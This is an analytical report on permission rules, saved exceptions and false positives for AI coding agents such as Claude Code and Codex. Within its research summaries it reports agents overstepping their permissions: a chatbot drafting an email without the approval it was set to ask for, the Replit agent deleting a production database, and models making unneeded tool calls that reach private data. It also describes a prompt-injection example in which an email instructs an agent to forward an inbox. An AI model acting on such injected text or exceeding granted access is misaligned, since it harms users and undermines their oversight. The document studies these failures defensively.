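# Approved exceptions and false positives in permission rules for AI agents

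## How permission rules for agents work, and how their errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and send messages. Each such action is a tool call. Because a wrong tool call can delete a database or send private data to a stranger, the program that connects the model to its tools checks tool calls against permission rules. An allow rule lets every matching call run, and a deny rule blocks it. An ask rule triggers a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to approve or refuse that one call before it runs.

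Permission rules are older than AI agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, place them in the tradition of access control lists and two principles of classical computer security: give a program only the privileges its task needs, and refuse when in doubt. Such rules are harder to write for agents because agents behave differently from run to run, their range of possible actions has no fixed limit, and the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. An attacker can therefore steer an agent by planting a sentence in a web page, which is called prompt injection. An agent can also do damage without an attacker by going beyond what the user asked for, which is called overreach.

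Rules that stop dangerous actions also stop many harmless ones. Users respond by approving actions out of habit, switching the checks off, or saving exceptions. An exception is a stored approval that lets a whole class of actions skip a check that would otherwise stop them.

### The path of a tool call

Claude Code, a coding agent that works in the terminal, is a good example because it has detailed public documentation. However, its maker, Anthropic, wrote that documentation, which describes how the product should behave. Suppose the model requests the command `npm test && git push origin main`, which runs a project's tests and, if they pass, uploads the code. The user has an allow rule, `Bash(npm test *)`, and an ask rule, `Bash(git push *)`. Bash is the tool the agent uses to run shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.

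Claude Code, not the model, compares the request with the rules. Instructions in the user's prompt influence only what the model attempts. A user or an organization can also install hooks, which are their own scripts that inspect a tool call before Claude Code applies the rules. A hook can block the call outright, but if it approves the call, deny and ask rules still apply.

Claude Code then splits the line at the `&&` into two commands. The whole line runs without a prompt only if each part is separately allowed, whereas a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Here the ask rule matches the upload, so the user sees a prompt, although the tests alone would have run without one.

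This order applies regardless of how specific the rules are. A deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command that begins with `aws`, even one that a narrower allow rule matches exactly. However, a mod, which is an installed extension that handles permission checks itself, can approve a command that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

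When a request matches no rule, Claude Code runs it without asking if it is one of a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`. According to Anthropic, what happens to other requests depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, most file edits, shell commands and network requests go to the user for approval. In auto mode, they go to a permission classifier, a second model that decides in the user's place, though an explicit ask rule still produces a prompt. Bypass mode runs nearly everything without permission prompts, but deny rules still apply. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this change in August for most individual and team plans.

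OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent, instead gives each rule a priority number, and the highest-ranking match decides whether to allow or refuse an action. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes four ways for a rule to match: an exact command, the beginning of a command, a general text pattern, and a danger pattern that refuses automatically. The built-in danger rules cover commands such as `rm -rf /`, which erases a disk, and no user setting overrides them. Bui nonetheless thinks the main defense should be to hide tools from the model rather than check actions as they are attempted, because a model that sees a tool can keep trying to use it. Claude Code hides a tool when a deny rule names the whole tool.

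### How long an approval lasts

Agents usually let users choose how long an approval lasts, with options such as once, for the current session or always. The sample prompt for `npm test` in Anthropic's documentation has four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that covers more than the command on the screen, because it allows `npm test` with anything after it. A rule's width is the number of actions it covers, which ranges from a single exact command to any command.

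How long an approval lasts depends on the action. Permission to edit files ends with the session. For a shell command or a web domain, "don't ask again" is permanent. Claude Code writes an allow rule into the project file `.claude/settings.local.json` and applies it to all later sessions in the same repository. If the user approves a chain of commands this way, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five from one answer. It offers a standing approval only where the prompt can show everything that the approval would allow.

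Several settings sources can apply at once, and Anthropic ranks them from highest to lowest: the organization's managed settings, command-line options, the user's own file for the project, the team's shared file, and the user's general file. For most settings, the higher source overrides the lower. But allow lists merge, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. To revoke a saved approval, a user has to delete the rule or add a deny or ask rule against it. A deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other. An administrator can make the managed settings the only source of permission rules, which cancels any rules users have saved. OpenDev also keeps approvals across sessions, in one file for the user and one for the project. If both files contain the same pattern, the project's rule applies.

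### The range of existing systems

Michael and Roesner, of the University of Washington, reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 in which users can influence an agent's permissions. They sorted the proposals by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how the system detects violations while the agent works. The proposals range from systems in which users write whole programs as policies to five that predict a policy from the task without asking the user for one.

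Three aims recur among the 21 proposals. Twelve try to spare the user effort, eleven express their rules in a formal language, and twelve detect violations by a fixed procedure or by asking the user, rather than leaving the judgment to a model. Michael and Roesner found none that meets all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn from the user's approvals and refusals at run time but provide no way to undo what they have learned.

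The researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave each agent access to a test mailbox or folder if the agent had such a setting, repeated tasks under every option, and then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

| Agent | Who decided on actions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user; at times a model, without notice | Make "Needs approval" produce a prompt every time |
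| Claude Cowork (desktop) | The user | Withdraw folder access from a session that already had it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, for every action under a permission | Approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The agent itself, in a remote browser | Set any permission rule |
| Codex (desktop) | The user, or a model if the user switched it on | Switch the model on for some tools only |

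The agent in the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was on "Needs approval". The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to the company in July. All five products are closed, so the researchers could observe behavior but not the mechanism behind it. Later versions may differ. Their main finding is that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model they had little control over.

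In a second survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems used approval at run time as of April 2026, and that none used a model to check actions against the user's intent. They treat the absence of such checks as evidence that people are indispensable. That evidence is now out of date, because Claude Code starts by default with a classifier that blocks, among other things, actions that go beyond the user's request. The count of 15 still shows how widely developers had adopted prompts by that spring.

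### Counting the errors

A check on tool calls produces a false positive when it stops a harmless action or sends it to the user, and a false negative when it lets through a harmful or unauthorized action. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all harmless actions that the check stops, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all harmful actions that it lets through.

Neither rate tells a user in front of a prompt how likely it is that this particular action is harmful. That depends also on the base rate, b, the share of all actions that are harmful before any check. Out of N actions, bN are harmful, and the check stops bN(1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it stops (1 − b)N × FPR of those. Dividing the harmful stopped actions by all stopped actions removes N and leaves:

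**share of stopped actions that are harmful = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]**

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small fraction of the harmless actions outnumbers all the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tool calls are harmful, and a check stops nine of them but also wrongly stops 5% of the harmless calls. That is about 500 harmless calls, so fewer than 2% of the calls it stops are harmful. Catching the tenth harmful call would barely change that figure. For half of the stopped calls to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

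In the limiting case, an agent asks about every action, so its FPR is 1 and its FNR is 0. The formula then reduces to b, which means that harmful actions make up the same share of the prompts as of all the agent's actions. The person who answers the prompts is a second check with separate error rates, and if that person approves a harmful action, it goes ahead despite the rule's FNR of 0.

These quantities depend on a judgment about what counts as harmful, which often can't be made from the text of a command alone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for a user who books through a small travel agency and too loose for one who never wants the details sent. Error rates therefore depend on whose labels are used, and a base rate measured in one group of users may not apply to another.

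### From false positive to exception

False positives slow users down. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that users could not start a large task and walk away. It also said that some developers skipped the checks altogether. Anthropic was promoting a replacement for the prompts, so it had reason to emphasize their drawbacks.

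Saving an exception is the milder response, and it starts a loop. A harmless action triggers a prompt, the user saves a rule to avoid the next one, and the rule also covers harmful actions that match the same pattern. At the next false positive, the user adds another rule. Wang and colleagues argue that "always allow" answers widen what the agent may do and that no system has a principled way to narrow it again. They infer this from the design of the products and do not count users' saved rules. Their most concrete example of an overly wide boundary is the coding agent Replit's deletion of a production database in July 2025, which they attribute to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent too much access, not to accumulated approvals.

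Bui draws the opposite lesson from building OpenDev. If approvals vanish at the end of each session, users must approve the same operations again and again. They develop approval fatigue, paying less attention to prompts as they repeat, and eventually approve everything. In Bui's view, saved approvals protect users' attention by removing pointless prompts. Bui bases this on experience as a developer and reports no measurements. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which overwhelmed users granted too many permissions, but those studies predate AI agents or concern other software.

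The formula shows where the two positions differ. If an agent at first asks about every action, and saved exceptions then cover a share h of the harmless actions and a share m of the harmful ones, the false positive rate falls from 1 to 1 − h and the false negative rate rises from 0 to m. With one harmful action in a thousand, h at 90% and m at 10%, the harmful share of the remaining prompts rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%, and the user has about a tenth as many prompts to read. If m is also 90%, the harmful share stays at 0.1%, and nine in ten harmful actions run without a prompt. Wide rules tend to raise both h and m.

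Exceptions protect the user better only if the gain in attention to the remaining prompts outweighs the harmful actions that no longer trigger a prompt. At m = 10%, the user would have to refuse the remaining harmful requests one ninth more often than before to break even. Neither Bui nor Wang and colleagues measured m or the change in attention, the two quantities on which their disagreement depends.

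## How saved exceptions pile up in Claude Code

In the August announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic published figures from June 2026 on how many Claude Code users save exceptions and how broad those exceptions are. Anthropic was arguing that users no longer reviewed much by hand, so it had a reason to choose figures that supported this. It did not publish the underlying data.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Out of |
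|---|---|---|
| Had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Had a rule that allowed any shell command | 5% | Not clear |
| Had a rule for a whole interpreter, such as `python` or `node` | Another 43% | Not clear |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

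An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so Anthropic treats a rule allowing one as practically equivalent to a rule allowing any command. The 5% and the 43% could be shares of all active users or only of the 49.5% who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of active users had a rule that amounts to full shell access, which is nearly everyone who had written a rule. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, the figure is about 24% of active users.

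In the 62%, someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` counts the same as someone who runs every session without checks. The 25% is a share of sessions rather than people, so heavy users count for more. It also doesn't separate sessions on a developer's own machine from those in a container or virtual machine, the only places where Anthropic recommends using bypass mode.

Anthropic adds that "that share" is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't specify which share. It most likely means the 49.5%, which the sentence is mainly about, but it could also mean the 43% with interpreter rules or the 48% with either kind of broad rule. Growth in the 49.5% would mean that more people are writing rules of some kind, perhaps narrow ones, whereas growth in the 48% would mean that more people are giving up the check on shell commands altogether.

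In either case, the growth rate is weak evidence about the long run. At one percentage point a week, the 49.5% would reach 100% within a year, so the rate has to fall. Anthropic doesn't say how many weeks it measured or whether it followed the same users throughout. A change in who uses the product could produce the same increase even if no individual user saved more rules. The figures also predate the switch to auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. New users therefore have fewer occasions to save a rule.

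### Why rules accumulate

Users can save an exception with one click when a prompt is holding up their work, but removing one takes a deliberate review. They have to open the `/permissions` dialog, which lists every rule and the settings file it comes from, and work out which rules are still necessary. A missing rule leads to another prompt, but an unneeded rule has no visible effect, so users get no signal that a review is due.

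The way Claude Code stores approvals makes a review even less likely. Each repository has its own file of saved rules, so a developer who works on twenty projects can end up with twenty lists. According to the blog post *Claude Code (Part 4)*, version control ignores this file automatically. Colleagues therefore don't see these rules, though they would see a change to the team's shared settings.

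The same post shows how much a single click can allow. In January 2026, its author let Claude Code run a command with `pwsh`, the PowerShell interpreter, and chose "don't ask again". Claude Code saved the rule `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which covers any PowerShell code the agent writes later. The author knew the approval covered `pwsh` commands in general, but a user has to know that `pwsh` is an interpreter to understand what that includes.

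Narrow rules often fail to match the actions they were meant for. Anthropic gives the example of `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, a rule intended to let the download tool `curl` reach only GitHub. It doesn't match a request to the same site over https, or one with an option before the address. The user then gets a prompt for something they thought they had already approved, and a wider rule is the easiest way to prevent the next prompt.

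*Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post on configuring Claude Code for uninterrupted work, describes how its author began with a separate pattern for each tool, including `git`, `gh` and `gcloud`, decided that this didn't work, and ended up allowing every shell command. The post presents the right configuration as one that users can set up once and then "never think about" again.

Companies that maintain allowlists for their staff have similar trouble. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that it was tedious to repeatedly curate approved commands by hand and see Claude Code reject piped commands, in which one program passes its output to the next. Vorwerck's post promotes auto mode, so the customers it cites probably aren't a representative sample. However, the complaint is consistent with the documented rules, which require separate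 approval for each part of a chained command.

The number of saved rules is a poor measure of risk. Each saved rule removes some future prompts, and so some chances to save another rule, which means the list grows more slowly as it covers more. A single rule that allows any shell command stops the growth altogether. A user with forty narrow rules may therefore be better protected than a user with only that one.

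### The older problem of "access denied" errors

System administrators dealt with a similar problem long before coding agents existed. When a legitimate user can't open a file or a web page, an administrator can end the complaint by granting exactly the missing permission or by granting a great deal more. Xu and colleagues studied such cases from online forums and mailing lists in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that administrators in that study resolved 38.1% of the issues by granting too much access, which introduced security vulnerabilities.

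Xu and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to trial and error. An administrator who sees only "Permission denied" doesn't know which setting caused the denial, so they change one setting after another until the error disappears. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a web server that couldn't reach a file because it lacked permission to pass through a directory higher up. That one permission would have been enough, but forum answers to such problems commonly recommend opening the whole directory tree to every account on the machine. In another case, the top-voted answer was to switch off the web server's access control completely.

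Shen and colleagues observe that users notify an administrator when the system denies them access but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. Those errors therefore persist, and organizations often discover them only after an attacker has exploited them, which can take months.

Better information greatly reduced mistakes in two experiments. Shen and colleagues built SecLog, a tool that helps developers add details to log messages, such as who was denied access, to which data and for which operation. They gave 32 administrators six real cases, and the administrators introduced 27 excessive grants with the original messages but only one with the improved messages. The second tool, Multiview, tries out changes to the configuration and lists the ones that solve the problem with the fewest new permissions. Among 20 participants, nine of them graduate students, it reduced the share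 of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0%. In both experiments, the researchers were testing their own tools on a handful of cases.

The parallel with Claude Code is only partial. The 38.1% comes from problems discussed publicly, which may have been harder than average. A Claude Code prompt also shows the command and the rule the user would save, so users have less reason to guess than an administrator with an uninformative log. But Claude Code users can grant an exception themselves when a prompt interrupts their work, while someone who can't open a file on a server usually has to ask an administrator for access.

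### Expiry dates, audits and suggested rules

Rules for shell commands would accumulate more slowly if they expired, as permission to edit files already does. But a fixed expiry date would bring back prompts for commands the user runs every day, and Bui blames this repetition for approval fatigue.

A rule could instead expire after several weeks without a match. Rules for routine commands would stay active, so users would see few extra prompts. This would remove rules left over from finished tasks, but not the most dangerous ones. In a Python project, `Bash(python:*)` matches something almost every day, so it would never expire.

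Regular audits are the other obvious remedy, and Claude Code partly supports them through its `/doctor` command, which checks the user's setup for problems. As Anthropic describes it, the command looks for unused skills (stored instructions for the model), plugins and connections to outside tools, and compares them with the space they take up in the model's context. Its permissions check offers to make auto mode the default, which would bring in a classifier to review actions, and to pre-approve read-only commands that the user frequently denies, which would add more exceptions. Anthropic's description doesn't include a search for unused allow rules.

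Another command, `/fewer-permission-prompts`, scans past sessions for clearly safe commands that caused repeated prompts, then recommends an allowlist in order of priority. The blog post *Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?* advises users to run it every few weeks as their work changes.

Such rules are the least risky kind of exception. They increase the share of harmless actions that run without a prompt (h in the earlier formula) and should barely affect the share of harmful ones (m), because commands that only read data can't change or delete anything. These commands can still bring a password or other secret into the model's context. The gain may also be smaller than the post suggests, because Claude Code now runs some read-only commands without asking, including two of the post's examples, `ls` and `git status`.

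The command starts from prompts, so it finds only missing rules. The same session history could also be used to find rules that are too broad. If `Bash(python:*)` had only ever matched `python manage.py test`, a tool could propose replacing it with a rule for that one command. This would help with broad rules that are still in use, which an expiry date based on use would leave in place.

Tools that suggest permissions from past behavior predate coding agents, and the earlier work also aimed to prevent wrongful denials. In *Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in access-control systems*, Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011) applied association rule mining, which finds events that tend to occur together, to records of who had accessed what. They used the patterns to predict which permissions people would need, so that an organization could grant them before people were denied access,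 though each change still required consent.

### Whether oversight disappears or moves

People who use exceptions and bypass mode approve fewer actions individually, but they may still oversee the agent by interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it returns control to the user.

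Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy: users stop checking every action in advance and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate fits that account, since new users can refuse an action at the prompt and so have less need to interrupt. The newsletter also cites the study's finding that, on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Part of the supervision therefore depends on the agent asking for help when it needs it.

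The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes more cautiously from the same study that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. This caution is reasonable because the study measured interruptions per turn, and turns vary in length. Among the longest-running turns, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, interrupting 9% of turns can mean less supervision per action than interrupting 5% did when they were new. For example, if a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30, the new user interrupts once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in about 333.

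An interruption comes after the agent has begun to act. It can stop a bad rewrite of a program halfway through, but it may come too late to prevent the deletion of a database. The interruption rates also don't distinguish between preventing damage and correcting the agent's course. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that Claude Code then required manual approval by default, so part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product. People who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which could explain some of the difference.

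The study measured automatic approval of whole sessions, so its hopeful interpretation applies less well to saved rules. Users who turn off prompts for a session know that none will come and can watch more closely, but someone who saved a rule months ago may have forgotten it and may still expect Claude Code to ask.

### How auto mode treats broad rules

Claude Code suspends the broadest of the accumulated exceptions when a session enters auto mode. It applies saved allow rules before it consults the classifier, so a rule for `python` would let the agent run any Python code without review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users had written such rules for convenience while approving actions by hand. The suspended rules are those that allow any shell command, script interpreters such as `python`, `node` and `ruby`, or the run commands of package managers,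 which can start arbitrary scripts. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.

Anthropic describes its suspension of broad rules as a best effort based on how people use the product and admits that any list of such rules will be incomplete. A broad rule missing from the list stays active, so the commands it covers never reach the classifier. For example, the documentation warns about `Bash(devbox run *)`, a rule for a program that runs other commands in a prepared development environment. The rule also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. Anthropic's examples of suspended rules do not mention such programs. The company could instead have listed the rules it knows to be narrow and suspended all others. An omission from that list would only send some harmless commands to the classifier, which would take time and might wrongly block some of them.

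The suspension also has no effect on sessions in bypass mode because, as Anthropic explains, allow rules already have no effect there. When the company made auto mode the default, it left pinned defaults unchanged and told users who had chosen another default that they might be asked once whether to switch. Users who had chosen to start in bypass mode could therefore keep doing so.

The suspension does not alter the settings files, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. This preserves the user's earlier choices, but it can defeat the purpose of switching. Two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed leave auto mode for sensitive work. One, at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, does so when Claude reviews a proposed code change on his behalf. The other, at the business software company Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.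 A user who did the same but had forgotten about a saved `Bash(python:*)` rule would get no prompt for Python commands in the sessions they most wanted to supervise.

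## How much a single allow rule lets through

The language an agent stores its rules in determines whether a user can save a rule narrower than one for all of Python. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, differ on this. The comparison below relies on both vendors' documentation.

### The rule languages of Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code compares its rules with the text of a command. A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command, so `Bash(npm run build)` allows only that command. For broader rules, Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the program and its subcommand, the word that determines what the program does. `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that display a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including those that delete or upload work. A space before the asterisk also narrows a rule, so `Bash(ls *)` matches only the file-listing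 command `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

An asterisk in the middle of a rule is easy to misjudge. In `Bash(git * main)`, it stands for the subcommand, so the rule covers both viewing the main branch and uploading to it. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still included this rule in a sample allowlist, next to a deny rule for `git push`. Claude Code now warns users at startup if they have an allow rule of this kind. Since the vendor's own sample included one, ordinary users will probably misjudge some of their rules too.

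Codex compares commands word by word instead of as a single string of text. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a pattern as a list in which each position holds one fixed word or several alternatives. For example, `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` matches commands that view or list pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. OpenAI documents no wildcard, so users can't accidentally allow arbitrary words in the middle of a command. However, a pattern fixes only the beginning of a command and anything may follow, so even the narrowest Codex rule allows more than the narrowest Claude Code rule.

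Matching word by word from the beginning also produces false positives. A Codex rule that allows `gh pr view` doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes before `view`, even though both commands only display a pull request.

An allow rule also has different effects in Codex and Claude Code. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes this limit from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission. A Codex allow rule lets the matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allow rule removes the prompt, and the sandbox is a separate setting.

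| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest rule | One exact command | The beginning of a command, with anything after it |
| Wildcards | Anywhere in the command | None documented, only lists of alternative words |
| Chained commands | Checks each part separately | Checks each part of a simple chain, and other scripts as a whole |
| Conflicting rules | Deny before ask before allow | The most restrictive rule applies |
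| Where a saved approval goes | A file for the repository | A file for the user |

The difference in the last row affects how many projects one approval can cover. A saved approval in Claude Code applies within one repository, whereas Codex writes it to a file in the user's home folder, so it can apply to every project. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks to leave the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to review the proposed rule carefully before accepting it.

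### Chains, conflicts and stated limits

Like Claude Code, Codex checks the parts of a chained command separately. In an example from OpenAI, this keeps an allow rule for `git add` from letting `git add . && rm -rf /` run.

Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script contains a variable or a loop, or redirects its output to a file, Codex compares the whole script with the rules as a single command, so an allow rule for one of its parts no longer matches. Claude Code analyzes more kinds of script, but in Manual mode it asks about any command it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

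This caution is sensible, but even with a good set of narrow rules, harmless but complicated commands still trigger prompts. Allowing the shell itself is the obvious way to remove those prompts, but it would also allow every other script.

In both Codex and Claude Code, an allow rule can't override a stricter one, so users have to rewrite a deny rule that blocks too much. Claude Code also interprets allow rules more narrowly than deny rules in some cases. For example, when a command begins with a setting for the program, such as `FOO=bar`, a deny rule still matches the command whatever the setting is, but an allow rule matches only if the setting is on a built-in list of safe ones.

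For some programs, Claude Code limits what a broad rule allows. For example, `find` searches for files, but certain options make it delete them or run other programs. `Bash(find *)` allows the searches but not those options. A user who regularly needs a particular deletion can save a rule for that exact command. Only some programs have these limits, because Anthropic has to add them for each one, but where they exist, users don't have to know every dangerous option.

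In Codex, a rule's author can check how broadly the rule matches by attaching examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule. Codex also has a separate command for testing a rules file. These tests reveal a mistake only if the author thinks of a suitable example, but they would have made the problem with `git * main` easy to find.

The vendors acknowledge some limits. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". It also says that a deny or ask rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". OpenAI labels its rules experimental. Denylists are also weak because whoever writes one must anticipate every dangerous command. *ShellSieve* (2026) examined 1,709 real denylists and found most of them incomplete.

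### The cost of the last 20 points

An invented example shows how the number of prompts can change without a matching change in protection. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day and asks permission for each one. Sixty are the same test command, 50 are read-only git commands, 40 run Python scripts, and 50 are various others. The user first saves narrow rules for the test command and the git commands, then considers a rule for Python.

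| Saved rules | Prompts removed | Prompts left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 |
| Test command and read-only git | 55% | 90 |
| The same, plus all of Python | 75% | 50 |

The narrow rules remove more than half of the prompts and add little risk. Read-only git commands can't change the project. The test command is somewhat riskier because it runs project code that the agent may have edited, so this rule is only as safe as the user's review of those edits.

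The Python rule removes another 20 percentage points. But the agent can write a script and then run it, so the rule lets it do nearly anything the user can do on that machine. Rules about individual commands and files provide little protection after that. For example, Anthropic notes that its deny rules for files don't apply to a Python script that opens a file itself.

How much protection the Python rule removes depends on why an agent would do harm. If an agent makes occasional mistakes, and its harmful commands are spread evenly over the 90 that would trigger prompts without the rule, then the rule lets 44% of the harmful commands (40 in 90) run without a prompt. The user has fewer prompts to read, but each is as likely as before to be for a harmful command. To stop as many harmful commands as before, the user would have to refuse the ones that still trigger prompts 1.8 times as often,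 which is impossible for anyone who already caught more than 56% of them.

Assuming that harmful actions are spread evenly across commands is too optimistic when an attacker influences the agent, because the attacker could have it do everything in Python. Nearly all harmful actions could then run without a prompt, even though Python accounts for only a fifth of the day's commands. Allowing those last 20 points therefore removes most of the protection.

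There is often a middle option between allowing all Python commands and allowing none. If 30 of the 40 Python commands run the same script, and the agent can't change that script without permission, a rule for this one command removes 15 of the 20 points. Allowing Python as a whole would remove only five more.

The wide rule would be more tempting in Claude Code than in this example. Claude Code already runs read-only git commands without asking, which leaves 150 prompts a day. The rule for the test command removes 40% of them, and the Python rule raises that to 67%. Anthropic's figures from June suggest that between a quarter and a half of active users already had a rule this wide, depending on how one reads them.

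### A similar mistake on the web

Website operators had the same problem with lists of trusted hosts. A site can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists, among other things, the hosts that scripts may come from. If an attacker inserts a script into a page, the browser should refuse to run it unless it comes from a listed host.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum et al., 2016) examined 26,011 distinct Content Security Policies from about 1.7 million hosts. Of the 15 hosts that sites most often listed for scripts, 14 also served content an attacker could misuse. As a result, about 76% of the distinct policies had script allowlists that attackers could bypass. Site operators had listed a host because they needed one script from it, but the entry covered everything else on that host. A rule that lets an agent run Python has the same defect, because the user wants to allow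 a few scripts but allows all of them.

The researchers proposed approving individual scripts instead. The site marks each script it trusts with a random value that changes every time the page loads, and the browser runs only scripts with the right value. This works well for websites because the operator knows in advance which scripts belong on the page. A coding agent constantly writes new commands, so approving each one would bring back the prompts that users wanted to avoid. Narrower rules for agents therefore have to describe a group of acceptable actions without listing each one.

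### Whether agents use the extra room

An overly wide rule would matter less if agents only did what a task required. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by giving seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email, with six tools available in each area. They determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request as literally worded. For example, a request for a checking account balance needs one tool, so a call that also retrieves the transaction history counts as unneeded.

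All seven models called more tools than necessary, with about 0.7 unneeded calls per request on average. The wording of the request had the largest effect. Precise requests led to almost no unneeded calls, while vague ones led to 2.7 times as many calls as necessary.

The researchers then added a list of permitted tools to the prompt. When the list contained exactly the necessary tools, the models kept to it almost perfectly and still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the list also contained other tools, the models made more unneeded calls, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools, and so accessed more private data. The share of necessary tools they called barely changed.

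To explain this, Zhang and colleagues model the choice of tools as a balance between two errors. Let c₊ be the cost of an unneeded call and c₋ the cost of omitting a necessary one. It is then worth calling a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it exceeds a threshold τ:

**τ = c₊ / (c₋ + c₊)**

If an omission costs four times as much as an unneeded call, τ is 20%, and the agent calls tools that it considers probably unnecessary. With n tools available, k of them necessary, and a share s of the others above the threshold, the expected number of unneeded calls is:

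**expected unneeded calls = (n − k) × s**

If s stays the same, each additional tool adds the same expected number of unneeded calls. If the additional tools are less and less relevant to the request, s falls and the increase slows. Zhang and colleagues observed such a slowdown in a separate test without permission lists, in which they varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48 and excess calls leveled off at around 24 tools. Users are more likely to save exceptions for tools related to their work, so for saved rules the increase is probably closer to proportional. The researchers present the model as an interpretation and don't claim that language models calculate this way.

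The models in the experiment read the permission list in their prompt, and no software enforced it. They could have taken the list as a suggestion to use everything on it. Claude Code applies its rules outside the model, so a saved allow rule may not change what the model attempts in the same way. The experiment's measure of task completion is also limited, because it records only whether a model called the necessary tools, not whether it used them correctly or finished the task.

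Human raters judged 340 unneeded calls and considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For precise requests, 93% were unwanted, but that figure is based on only 30 calls. The results are therefore better evidence about overreach than about serious harm.

### Progent: new rules for each task

The exact lists in this experiment worked because the researchers already knew which tools each request needed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model work this out at the start of each task, then applies the resulting rules to every tool call. A rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

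In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In it, the agent finds instructions to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The model that writes the policy therefore proposes letting the agent read email and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack messages to that name. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

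The attacker could also try to influence the model that writes the policy, since it reads the same material. Progent therefore checks every proposed change with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another does not. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only under this condition:

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

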